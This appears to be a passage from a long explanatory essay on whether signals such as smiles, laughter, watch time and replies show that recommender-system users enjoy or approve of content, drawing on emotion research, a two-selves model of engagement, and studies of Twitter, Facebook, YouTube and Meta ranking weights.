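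A system may learn more about what a person feels from the situation than from the person's face. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, Barrett and colleagues used photographs of experienced actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors' expressions were even moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise. One group of people rated the emotion in each scenario, a second rated the actor's face alone, and a third rated the two together. The scenario ratings predicted the combined ratings better than the face ratings did. A feed already has a record of which clip was playing, so a camera may add less information about the viewer's feelings than its designers expect.

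Body sensors have the same problem. Siegel and colleagues (2018) pooled studies of the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and sweating, and found that its activity varied substantially between instances of the same emotion.

### Smiling at a lost form

A feed might only need to detect whether a reaction was pleasant or unpleasant, without distinguishing anger from disgust. A smile looks like the obvious sign of a pleasant reaction.

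In *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, Hoque and Picard (2011) compared acted and real emotions at the MIT Media Lab. They first asked people to recall frustrating or delightful situations and act out the feeling. Then they delighted people with a video of a cute baby and frustrated them with a long form that lost all its contents on submission, as Alabama Public Radio's *Did you know most people smile when they are frustrated?* describes. About 90% of people did not smile when acting frustrated, but about 90% did when they really were frustrated.

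If designers had rewarded the form for making people smile, it would have scored very well by losing their answers. The results also count against training on actors. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) reports that acted expressions were much easier for a computer to classify than natural ones, so high accuracy on acted faces is weak evidence of how a system will do with real users.

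People may smile at a lost form because smiles are mainly for other people. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* argues that facial displays are flexible social signals that serve the interests of whoever makes them, rather than eruptions of emotion. In a 1979 study at a bowling alley, Kraut and Johnston found that bowlers seldom smiled while facing the pins, even after a good roll, but often smiled once they turned around to their friends. If smiles are social signals, someone might smile at a lost form to show an experimenter that she is taking it well. Someone alone with her phone might enjoy a clip and hardly move her face.

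### Wanting and liking

Even if the system correctly recognizes that the clip amused her, she may not want more clips like it. People generally want more of what they enjoy, but experiments by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge show that wanting and enjoyment depend on partly separate systems in the brain. Berridge uses "wanting" for the pull that draws an animal toward something and "liking" for the pleasure of having it.

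Berridge measures liking by an involuntary reaction. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In 1989, Berridge, Venier and Robinson destroyed the neurons that supply dopamine, a chemical messenger, to much of the rats' forebrain. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if left alone with food. But when the researchers ran sugar water into their mouths, the rats still licked their lips normally. By Berridge's measure, they still liked the taste even though they no longer wanted to eat.

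Wyvell and Berridge showed the reverse in 2000. They injected rats with amphetamine, which raises dopamine, in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. The rats then worked much harder for sugar whenever they met a cue they had learned to associate with it, but the sugar produced no more lip-licking than before.

An animal can even want something painful. In 2020, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge used laser light to activate neurons in the amygdala when rats encountered a metal rod that gave electric shocks. The rats kept going back to touch the rod. An observer who counted only approaches would have concluded that they enjoyed touching it.

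In these experiments the researchers intervened directly in rats' brains, so the results don't show how often wanting and liking diverge when a person is scrolling through videos. The two usually go together. The clearest human exception is addiction, where people may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Still, the distinction helps sort the signals engineers collect. Clicks, and some of the time people spend on an item, are closer to wanting, while smiles and laughter are closer to liking.

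People can be attentive and physically aroused without enjoying or preferring what they see. In 1993, Lang, Greenwald and colleagues showed people photographs that ranged from pleasant to very unpleasant. Activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning correlated with how pleasant people found a picture. Sweating and the time they chose to spend looking correlated with how exciting they found it, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. This makes sense, because an animal that paid attention only to what it enjoyed would miss predators. So a long look at a clip is even weaker evidence of enjoyment than a smile.

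### Enjoying a joke and approving of it

Berridge's "wanting" is also narrower than the ordinary word. A smoker who has decided to quit can feel the pull of a cigarette and enjoy smoking it. In the ordinary sense, she still doesn't want to smoke, and she would be annoyed if a friend kept offering her cigarettes because she looked happy smoking the last one.

The woman with the phone is in a similar position. She enjoyed laughing, but she can enjoy the experience and disapprove of what caused it, which was a stranger's humiliation. Her laugh also doesn't specify what she found funny. It might have been the timing, an odd word or the teller's face. A laugh comes without the description that endorsement requires. The system has to supply one, and if it files the clip under "cruel jokes" when she was laughing at the wordplay, it will get her wrong even if she has no objection to the clip at all.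 (Whether the joke deserved a laugh is a further question.)

A negative reaction also doesn't necessarily show disapproval. A man who cries throughout a documentary about a famine may think it the best film he has seen that year and be glad someone recommended it. Jaques and colleagues' sketching system counted sadness against a drawing, which was reasonable for cartoon cats, but a film recommender with the same rule would stop showing him such documentaries.

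### How much one laugh is worth

A laugh can still be some evidence of approval. How much depends on how often people laugh at jokes they approve of and how often they laugh at jokes they don't. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for cruel jokes, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose people approve of half of such jokes, and laugh at 80% of those and 50% of the rest.

Take 200 jokes. People approve of 100 and laugh at 80 of them. They disapprove of the other 100 and laugh at 50 of those. That makes 130 laughs, 80 of them at jokes that people approve of:

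P(approve | laugh) = 80 / (80 + 50) ≈ 0.62

The laugh raises the chance that the woman approved from 50% to only about 62%. A system that took every laugh as approval and showed another such joke would be wrong about 38% of the time.

The absence of a laugh is more informative here. People stay silent at 20 of the jokes they approve of and 50 of the others, so silence lowers the chance of approval from 50% to about 29%. Other rates give very different results:

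| Laugh at jokes they approve of | Laugh at jokes they don't | Chance of approval after a laugh | Chance of approval after no laugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 40% | 25% | 62% | 44% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 38% | 71% |

How strongly a laugh indicates approval depends on the ratio between how often people laugh at jokes they approve of and how often they laugh at jokes they disapprove of. If people laughed half as often at everything, the figure would still be 62%, because 40 to 25 is the same ratio as 80 to 50. If they laugh equally often at both kinds of joke, a laugh is no evidence of approval, however amused they are. If discomfort makes them laugh more at the jokes they disapprove of, a laugh is evidence against approval.

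The chance that someone who laughs at a joke approves of it also depends on how likely approval was before the laugh. Suppose the woman has already told the feed that she dislikes cruel jokes, and that people who say this approve of only 10% of such jokes. With the original rates, a laugh raises the chance of approval from 10% to 15%, so it would be a mistake to treat the laugh as overturning what she said.

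Repeated laughs may not justify more confidence than a single laugh. Suppose a system wants to know whether a user approves of cruel jokes as a type, and she laughs at ten in a row. If each laugh counts as separate evidence, with 80% of people who approve and 50% of people who disapprove laughing at any given joke, the chance that she approves rises from 50% to about 99%. But perhaps half of the people who disapprove laugh at all cruel jokes out of habit and the other half at none, while 80% of the people who approve laugh at all of them. Then ten laughs are no more informative than one, and the chance is still 62%. Designers who simply multiply the probabilities, as Cui and colleagues did for events in their bus game, would end up nearly certain that she approves when the evidence hardly supports it.

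### What better sensors could fix

Some of these errors come from poor measurement. Suppose a camera detects 90% of laughs but also reports a laugh in 10% of the cases where there was none. With the original rates, a reported laugh raises the chance of approval to about 60%. A perfect camera would raise it only to 62%, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether her laugh meant approval.

A better sensor would help more if it could tell different kinds of laugh apart. Frustrated and delighted smiles seem to differ in their timing. According to Live Science's *Frustrated?*, people who looked at images of the real smiles from the MIT experiment were right only about half the time, while a computer with timing information was right 90% of the time. Barrett and colleagues expect AI to read emotion more reliably if it uses voice, words and context.

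Suppose a system could divide laughs into hearty and uneasy ones. Of the 80 laughs at jokes people approve of, 60 are hearty and 20 uneasy. Of the 50 at jokes they disapprove of, 15 are hearty and 35 uneasy. A hearty laugh would then raise the chance of approval to 80%, and an uneasy one would lower it to 36%, so the system could predict approval better than from laughter alone. An engineer could test whether laughs divide this way by recording people's laughs and asking what they thought of the jokes.

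She would have to ask them, because there is nothing else to check the sensor against. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* points out that emotion has no ground truth outside the person who feels it, and that researchers usually measure it by asking. The division also works only if disapproval affects the laugh. Some people find a cruel joke as funny as a kind one but still object to it, and their laughs may be identical in everything a sensor could record. Others have no opinion yet when they laugh. If the woman made up her mind only when her friend asked about the clip, even a perfect recording of her face and brain during those forty seconds would not contain her answer.

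## How time spent can rise while the benefit to the user falls

Time spent looks like better evidence than a laugh, because the woman with the phone had more control over how long she watched. If people do what they prefer, longer sessions mean a feed is serving its users better. Engineers build this assumption, called revealed preference, into most of their models of users.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions whether consumption shows benefit, using the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. The paper uses a mathematical model of a user with two selves to work out when consumption is a good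 guide to benefit.

### Two selves and a feed

The user in the model watches items one after another. Her impulsive self reacts only to the current item and, with probability p, makes her continue to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, from "moreish", a British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

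The reflective self gains v on average from each item until it has nothing more to gain in that session. After each item, there is a probability q that it can still gain from the next. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever she would otherwise have done with the time.

A session therefore has two phases. Let L be the expected number of items in the first, while the reflective self is still gaining. She watches one item, and with probability q she is back where she started:

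L = 1 + qL, so L = 1/(1 − q)

In the second phase the reflective self would like to leave, but it only gets the chance when an item fails to hook her. Let M be the expected number of these extra items. With probability p she watches one more and then faces the same odds again:

M = p(1 + M), so M = p/(1 − p)

Adding the two phases gives the expected session length:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

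Each item in the first phase brings her v − W. Each extra item brings her nothing and costs W:

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user also decides, on reflection, whether to open the app, and she knows roughly how sessions tend to go. If she expects a session to do her more harm than good, she stays away.

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9. If nothing in the feed is moreish (p = 0), she watches 10 items on average, for a net benefit of 10. The table shows what happens when the platform changes the content.

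| Feed | p | q | v | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as she will put up with | 10/11 | 0.9 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 20 | 4 |

Raising p to 0.8 adds four items to the session and reduces the benefit by four units. At p = 10/11, the session has doubled to 20 items and she gains nothing from it. If p rises any further, she quits and the session length drops to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this drop to going "cold turkey," and it would explain why the people who delete their accounts are often the heaviest users.

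This outcome doesn't depend on the numbers chosen here. As long as she keeps opening the app, a higher p always means a longer session. A platform that maximizes session length by changing only p will therefore raise it until her benefit reaches zero.

### What the platform can see

In the third and fourth rows of the table, the platform records the same average session of 20 items, but the user's benefit is zero in one and 20 in the other. The platform can't tell from session length alone which feed it is running.

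This can happen even when a platform wants only to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues assume such a platform, which has to judge users' happiness from their behavior. If it tests the first two feeds against each other, it will find that the second holds people 40% longer and adopt it, believing that it makes them happier. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder the feed would make the same mistake if she had only the same data. Some researchers are careful to distinguish engagement from benefit. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much engagement the recommendations add but avoids precise claims about whether viewers were better off.

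The last row of the table shows that engagement can mislead even when nobody is impulsive. A person learning to fix a tap may need to watch a long series of videos when one short video would have been enough. She chooses to watch each one because it is still slightly better than the alternative, but she would have gained more from the short version. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the feed that maximizes engagement can be worse for the user than the best available feed only if it is more moreish or keeps her interested for longer with items of lower value.

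So maximizing engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Sessions then differ in length mainly because some content stays interesting for longer, as in the fourth row. This is the salad case, and there is no reason to think it is rare. For example, if people spend longer reading an encyclopedia, it is probably doing them good.

Moreishness is not always bad either, since what hooks people may also make an item worth watching. Suppose v = 2 + p, while W and q keep their original values. As p goes from 0 to about 0.68, the session grows from 10 items to about 12 and the benefit rises from 10 to nearly 15. After that the benefit falls, reaching zero when the session is about 30 items long. A platform that watched only the early part would have good evidence that engagement and benefit rise together, and would then keep raising p after the benefit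 had peaked.

The value of the user's alternatives matters as much as the content. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) contrasts someone who would otherwise be doomscrolling with a student who is putting off studying for an exam. In the second row of the table, lowering W to 0.5 raises the benefit from 6 to 13, while raising W to 1.5 turns it into a loss of 1. The student would be better off if the feed were duller or recommended nothing.

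The reflective self decides whether to visit, so the number of visitors provides information that session length doesn't. With p = 0, the original feed is worth opening for anyone who values their time at less than 2 per item. At p = 0.8, that limit falls to about 1.4. Making a feed more moreish should therefore lengthen sessions but reduce the number of visitors, so that combination is a warning sign.

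It could also ask users how many items they meant to watch. If they say 10 and they watched 14, then M is 4 and p must be 0.8. People seem to be fairly good at answering such questions about themselves. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that a person's own guess about a film predicted their later rating better than all the recommender's signals combined.

### Whether people overuse feeds

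The model shows what would happen if people had two selves, but not that they do. The best evidence that they do comes from an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe in *Digital addiction* (2026). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and tracked how long participants spent on social media, including YouTube and web browsers. Some participants received a tool for setting daily limits on each app, with the limits starting the next day. Nobody had to use the tool, but 89% did, and average time on the apps in this group fell by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

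This is a problem for anyone who relies only on behavior as evidence, because paying for a limit is also behavior, and it conflicts with the behavior the limit prevents.

Using these results and an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. In the second row of the table, 4 of the 14 items (29%) are extra, so that example is plausible, though the two models define the excess differently. The estimated excess was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

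People who overuse a product can still be better off with it, like the user in the second row, who is still 6 ahead. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American users, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

The experiment took place before short videos took over many feeds, and its participants were not representative of the country. The researchers also helped people set their limits, which probably made the tool more effective. In another part of the experiment, participants who had earned money for cutting their use were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than others six weeks after the payments stopped. This suggests that use is partly a habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues leave out, so viewing extra items today may lead people to view more tomorrow.

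### Whose preferences count

All the benefits in the table are benefits to the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat its preferences as the person's "actual" preferences, and the impulsive self as an obstacle to satisfying them. This is a moral premise that no experiment could establish, and the mathematics would work just as well without it.

Economists also often side with the long-run self when they model impatience. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, objects that one could equally say people are happiest living in the moment and overthink their decisions about the future. He notes that few people on their deathbeds wish they had spent longer at the office, and wonders whether economists favor the long-run self because they are "successful workaholics" who think everyone else should be more like them. He makes an exception for substance addiction,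 where there is independent evidence that something has gone wrong in the brain, but he doesn't think this justifies siding with the long-run self everywhere else.

Suppose, then, that the impulsive self's enjoyment counts. Let e be the average enjoyment that the user gets from each extra item, and assume that v already includes any enjoyment in the first phase. An extra item now brings e − W instead of −W:

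benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) + (e − W)p/(1 − p)

With the original values of W, v and q, the results are:

| Enjoyment per extra item (e) | Benefit at p = 0.8 (14 items) | Benefit at p = 10/11 (20 items) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 15 |

If e is below 1, which is the value of her time elsewhere, the longer session is still worse for her, though by less than before. If e is above 1, the more moreish feed is better for her, and a platform that maximizes engagement benefits her. So time spent can still rise while benefit falls when we give the impulsive self some weight, as long as e stays below 1.

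A user may delete an app even if she enjoys it enough to make staying worthwhile, because the model leaves that decision to her reflective self, which may ignore e altogether. At p = 10/11 and e = 0.5, her reflective self would be indifferent between staying and leaving, although she would give up a benefit of 5 by leaving.

The size of e is partly an empirical question, and we can't infer it from a high p. Since wanting and liking can occur separately, as in Berridge's rats, people may keep swiping through clips they don't enjoy. A camera could help estimate e, because someone who laughs through the four extra clips is probably getting more from them than someone who watches them blankly. Her laughter would be evidence of how large e is, but it couldn't show whether e should count.

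A deeper objection is that there may be no reflective self with settled preferences to discover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. With perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, Joe would know exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that knowledge need not settle which matters more to him. He might still take whichever is in front, without making any mistake in reasoning.

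Planning ahead doesn't remove the problem. Infante and colleagues cite a field experiment in which workers chose snacks for the following week. They picked unhealthy ones more often when choosing in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. How many videos the woman "really" wants to watch may likewise depend on when someone asks her. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea of true preferences against part of this criticism, arguing that it doesn't need a rational agent hidden inside the person if it relies on a different notion of rationality.

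*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a standard that never overrules a person's choices, which would let a designer avoid taking sides when those choices conflict. Roughly, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If a user sets a limit of 10 videos in the morning but watches 14 at night, neither number counts as better. The standard favors neither choice, so it gives the designer no guidance in these cases.

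Anwar and colleagues model the user as one self rather than two. In their model, each item has some enrichment, meaning whatever the user genuinely wants to get out of it, and some temptation. She chooses by a weighted sum of the two, but only enrichment counts as a benefit. Someone still has to make a moral judgment, which in this model is that temptation counts for nothing.

The premise that people's reflective judgment should take priority over their actual use is easiest to defend for those who would pay to limit that use, because they have chosen that priority themselves. Whether reflection should take priority in other cases depends on what gives deliberate approval its authority.

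### Steering the feed by behavior

A user who knows that the feed learns from her could skip tempting items to get better ones. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead she would have to think. In the paper's model, her reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm maximizes engagement and uses each decision to infer what kind of user she is.

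One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 9, and the singer keeps people listening for longer. If enough other listeners prefer the singer, the service plays the singer by default. If she refuses, she gives up 9 now but reveals her taste and gets calm music from then on.

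Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on γ, the weight she gives to each step compared with the one before it. Accepting the singer every time is worth r(a)/(1 − γ) to her. Refusing once and then getting calm music is worth γr(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better only if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b). Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that she takes into account:

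1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here she needs a horizon of more than 10 steps. The threshold would be 2 steps if the singer were worth 5, and 100 if the singer were worth 9.9. Steering is therefore hardest when the better item is only slightly better. A short-sighted user then loses little on each song, but the losses continue with every song. If her horizon is below the threshold, she accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm never learns that she wanted anything else.

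A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance, because the user can reveal her taste without completely giving up the tempting item. Suppose the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button reduces her utility by 0.5. By Shirali's formula, the horizon she needs falls from 10 steps to 6.

Real users probably need more foresight than this. Shirali assumes that users know how rewarding each item is and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, so a single refusal can be enough. A real service might respond only after several refusals, and the user would lose something with each one.

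To steer the algorithm, the user also needs a signal she can withhold. Shirali's algorithm learns from the decision to engage, which the reflective self controls. If a feed played clips automatically and learned from laughter, the woman would signal a taste for cruel jokes whenever one made her laugh, no matter how far ahead she was thinking.

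## How recommender systems weigh attention against stated approval

Most feeds learn from many signals at once, and their engineers choose a numerical weight for each one. If a user watches a cruel joke to the end and then presses "not interested," the two signals conflict, and the weights largely determine whether the feed shows her more jokes like it.

### A weighted sum

When someone opens a feed, the recommender gathers candidate items and predicts how this person would respond to each. It might estimate the chance that she will press "like," the chance that she will reply and the number of seconds she will watch. It then multiplies every prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

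score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a prediction and each w is its weight. Items with higher scores go nearer the top of the feed.

Suppose a recommender system is ranking another cruel joke against a gardening clip, and it gives a like a weight of 1 and "not interested" a weight of −10.

| | Cruel joke | Gardening clip |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 2% | 0.5% |
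| Expected watch time | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Score at 0.01 per second | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Score at 0.02 per second | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Raising the weight on each second of watch time from 0.01 to 0.02 moves the joke above the gardening clip into first place, although the predictions about the woman stay the same. The order switches at 0.012, and an engineer can't work out from the predictions whether the weight should be above or below that.

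Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X, formerly Twitter, released the working weights of its main feed on August 13, 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, describes about sixty predictions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. Each second of viewing has a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds of expected viewing add as much as a like that is certain to happen.

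The weights reflect both how much X values each action and how rare the action is. Few people report posts, so the predicted chance of a report is usually tiny and would make little difference without a large weight. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, and doesn't count the likes and reports a post has already received. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as some users concluded after dividing 234 by 0.5.

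For the same reason, similar clips can still rank at the top after the woman presses "not interested." The press leads the system to predict that she is more likely to press the button on such clips, but that prediction is only one of many terms the formula adds up. A long enough expected watch time can outweigh it unless the designers add a separate rule that removes those clips.

### From ratings to clicks and back

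Early recommenders relied more on stated approval, such as Netflix's star ratings. According to the Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, designers found it hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, and began to use clicks and purchases instead.

In 2011, YouTube was optimizing for clicks and views, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps clicking on videos of people talking about the match in their bedrooms. Each of those clicks counted as a success. The company added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. It kept the change because it thought viewers were getting more value.

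Watch time was also a flawed measure because people sometimes regretted what they had stayed up watching. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. In 2026, a YouTube director quoted in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* described a viewer who stays to the end for a payoff that never comes. Watch time alone would make that video look like a success.

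In 2016 Facebook began letting people respond to posts with emoji for love, laughter, surprise, sadness and anger. People choose these reactions voluntarily to express an emotion, but not necessarily to rate the post. A woman who clicks the angry face under a story about a factory closing may be angry with the owners and glad to have seen the story.

According to internal documents that The Washington Post described in 2021, Facebook started counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. There was some reason to give reactions more weight than likes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, who had found that actions requiring more effort, such as choosing a reaction over a plain like, tend to be better for keeping users. But Facebook's data scientists found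 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. In September 2020, the company cut the weight on anger to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that as posts get closer to breaking Facebook's rules, people engage with them more "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

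### What Twitter amplified

The most direct comparison between what a ranking algorithm selects and what its users say they want comes from a study of Twitter. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that hid the page while recording the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Because this second list reflects whom people chose to follow, comparing the two shows what the ranking adds.

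Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions they thought the author was expressing, how it made them feel, whether it was political and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The table shows the difference in ratings between the algorithm's picks and the most recent tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings of the recent tweets typically varied.

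| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 each), and they made readers feel worse about those opponents (−0.17). Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because they expected a company that tests for retention to favor pleasant content.

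Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose, so the behavior it relied on was some guide to what they wanted. But it picked political tweets that people wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it. Yet in Twitter's own earlier experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see more like them (yes, indifferent or no), and kept the top ten. This list was bound to score higher than the algorithm's on stated preference, because the researchers built it from those answers. It was also less angry, partisan and hostile, and made readers happier.

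Nearly all of the reduction in partisan tweets came from showing readers fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without increasing readers' exposure to their own side. But that rule reflects the designer's judgment about what is good for readers, not something readers asked for.

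Nobody used the re-ranked feed, so the audit can't show whether people would have come back to it. The pool of tweets available for re-ranking was also small, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. It may have included few civil tweets from people's opponents, which they might welcome if a platform offered them. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The audit measured only immediate feelings, and whether they last is disputed. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between parties. But in an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, described by Nature Asia (2026), turning on the algorithmic feed shifted political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after people switched it off.

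### Deliberate actions that aren't approval

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the ranking picks political posts that people don't want. The study compared the personal values of 715 American users, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those the algorithm amplified (−0.15).

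The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41, but the posts they replied to hardly matched them (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They did not test this causally, and the data on people's own likes and replies came from only 149 participants. In a replication, the posts the algorithm selected were slightly aligned with Republicans' values, though still misaligned with Democrats'.

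404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, posts written to make them angry. X responded by giving extra weight to predicted replies between friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the published code, the weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other.

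Writing a reply takes more thought than almost anything else people do in a feed, so designers who give the most weight to the most deliberate actions will give a lot of weight to arguments. Endorsement requires approval as well as deliberateness, and counting replies doesn't show whether the people replying approve of the post.

### Predicting what people would say

Designers can measure approval more directly by asking users about it, but most users never answer. Many companies therefore show a survey question to a random sample of users and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. By 2024, five of the seven platforms at the workshop were doing this. YouTube tests its model on survey answers held out of the training data.

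Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company asks some viewers of short videos to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict these ratings, partly from the main system's predictions about behavior. The company thus uses deliberate answers to interpret behavior, as the experiment with computer-drawn sketches used them to interpret facial expressions.

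According to the surveys, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules classed as matching a person's interests did match them. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its positive predictions were still wrong. When Meta gave stated approval more weight in a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

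Stated approval depends on which question people are asked. The woman might say that a cruel joke matches her interests and still not want another one. According to workshop participants, people often answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. Many answer 4 or 5 to almost everything, so a question such as whether a post was "worth your time" barely separates good posts from adequate ones. Companies can also try different wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify a change they already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its own measures of misinformation.

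Predicted answers may also have less influence than their weight suggests. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If its model is well calibrated, the predictions stay close to the average and vary only a fifth as much as real answers do. Suppose the same platform can predict watch time with a correlation of 0.6. If it puts both signals on the same scale and gives them equal weight, differences in predicted watch time will move the ranking three times as much as differences in predicted answers. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast, emotional responses are generally easier to predict than considered ones, so systems trained to predict behavior favor them even if nobody intends this.

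A company can also use surveys without predicting anyone's answers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. If they do, the company can keep using its plentiful behavioral data. If satisfaction falls, it should rely on engagement less.

### Whether people come back

Recommender systems can also measure return visits instead of time spent. In the model of a user with two selves, opening the app is a reflective decision even when staying on it is not. But returns take months to measure, and most companies' experiments last no more than a few weeks.

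Short experiments usually lead to the same decision as longer ones. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered evidence from 26 experts at a workshop, most of them from online platforms. The paper cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

Content quality is one of the main exceptions. Facebook turned off many of its quality measures, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. In both cases, an engineer who relied on the early results would have chosen the feed that people ended up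 using less.

Pinterest's ranking system learns from whether people return to items they have saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain*, a 2025 paper on the method, reports a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95–1.42%. Someone who saves a recipe and opens it again four days later has chosen it twice, which is better evidence of approval than looking at it for a long time.

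But opening an app can be as habitual as scrolling through it, and Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggested that social media use is partly a habit. A return visit is also a signal about the whole feed. If the woman opens the app every morning for the gardening clips, her visits will count in favor of a feed that also contains cruel jokes. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey used at Meta that asks people whether they would come back for content like a particular item, so their answers apply to that kind of content rather than to the whole feed.

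### Buttons and written instructions

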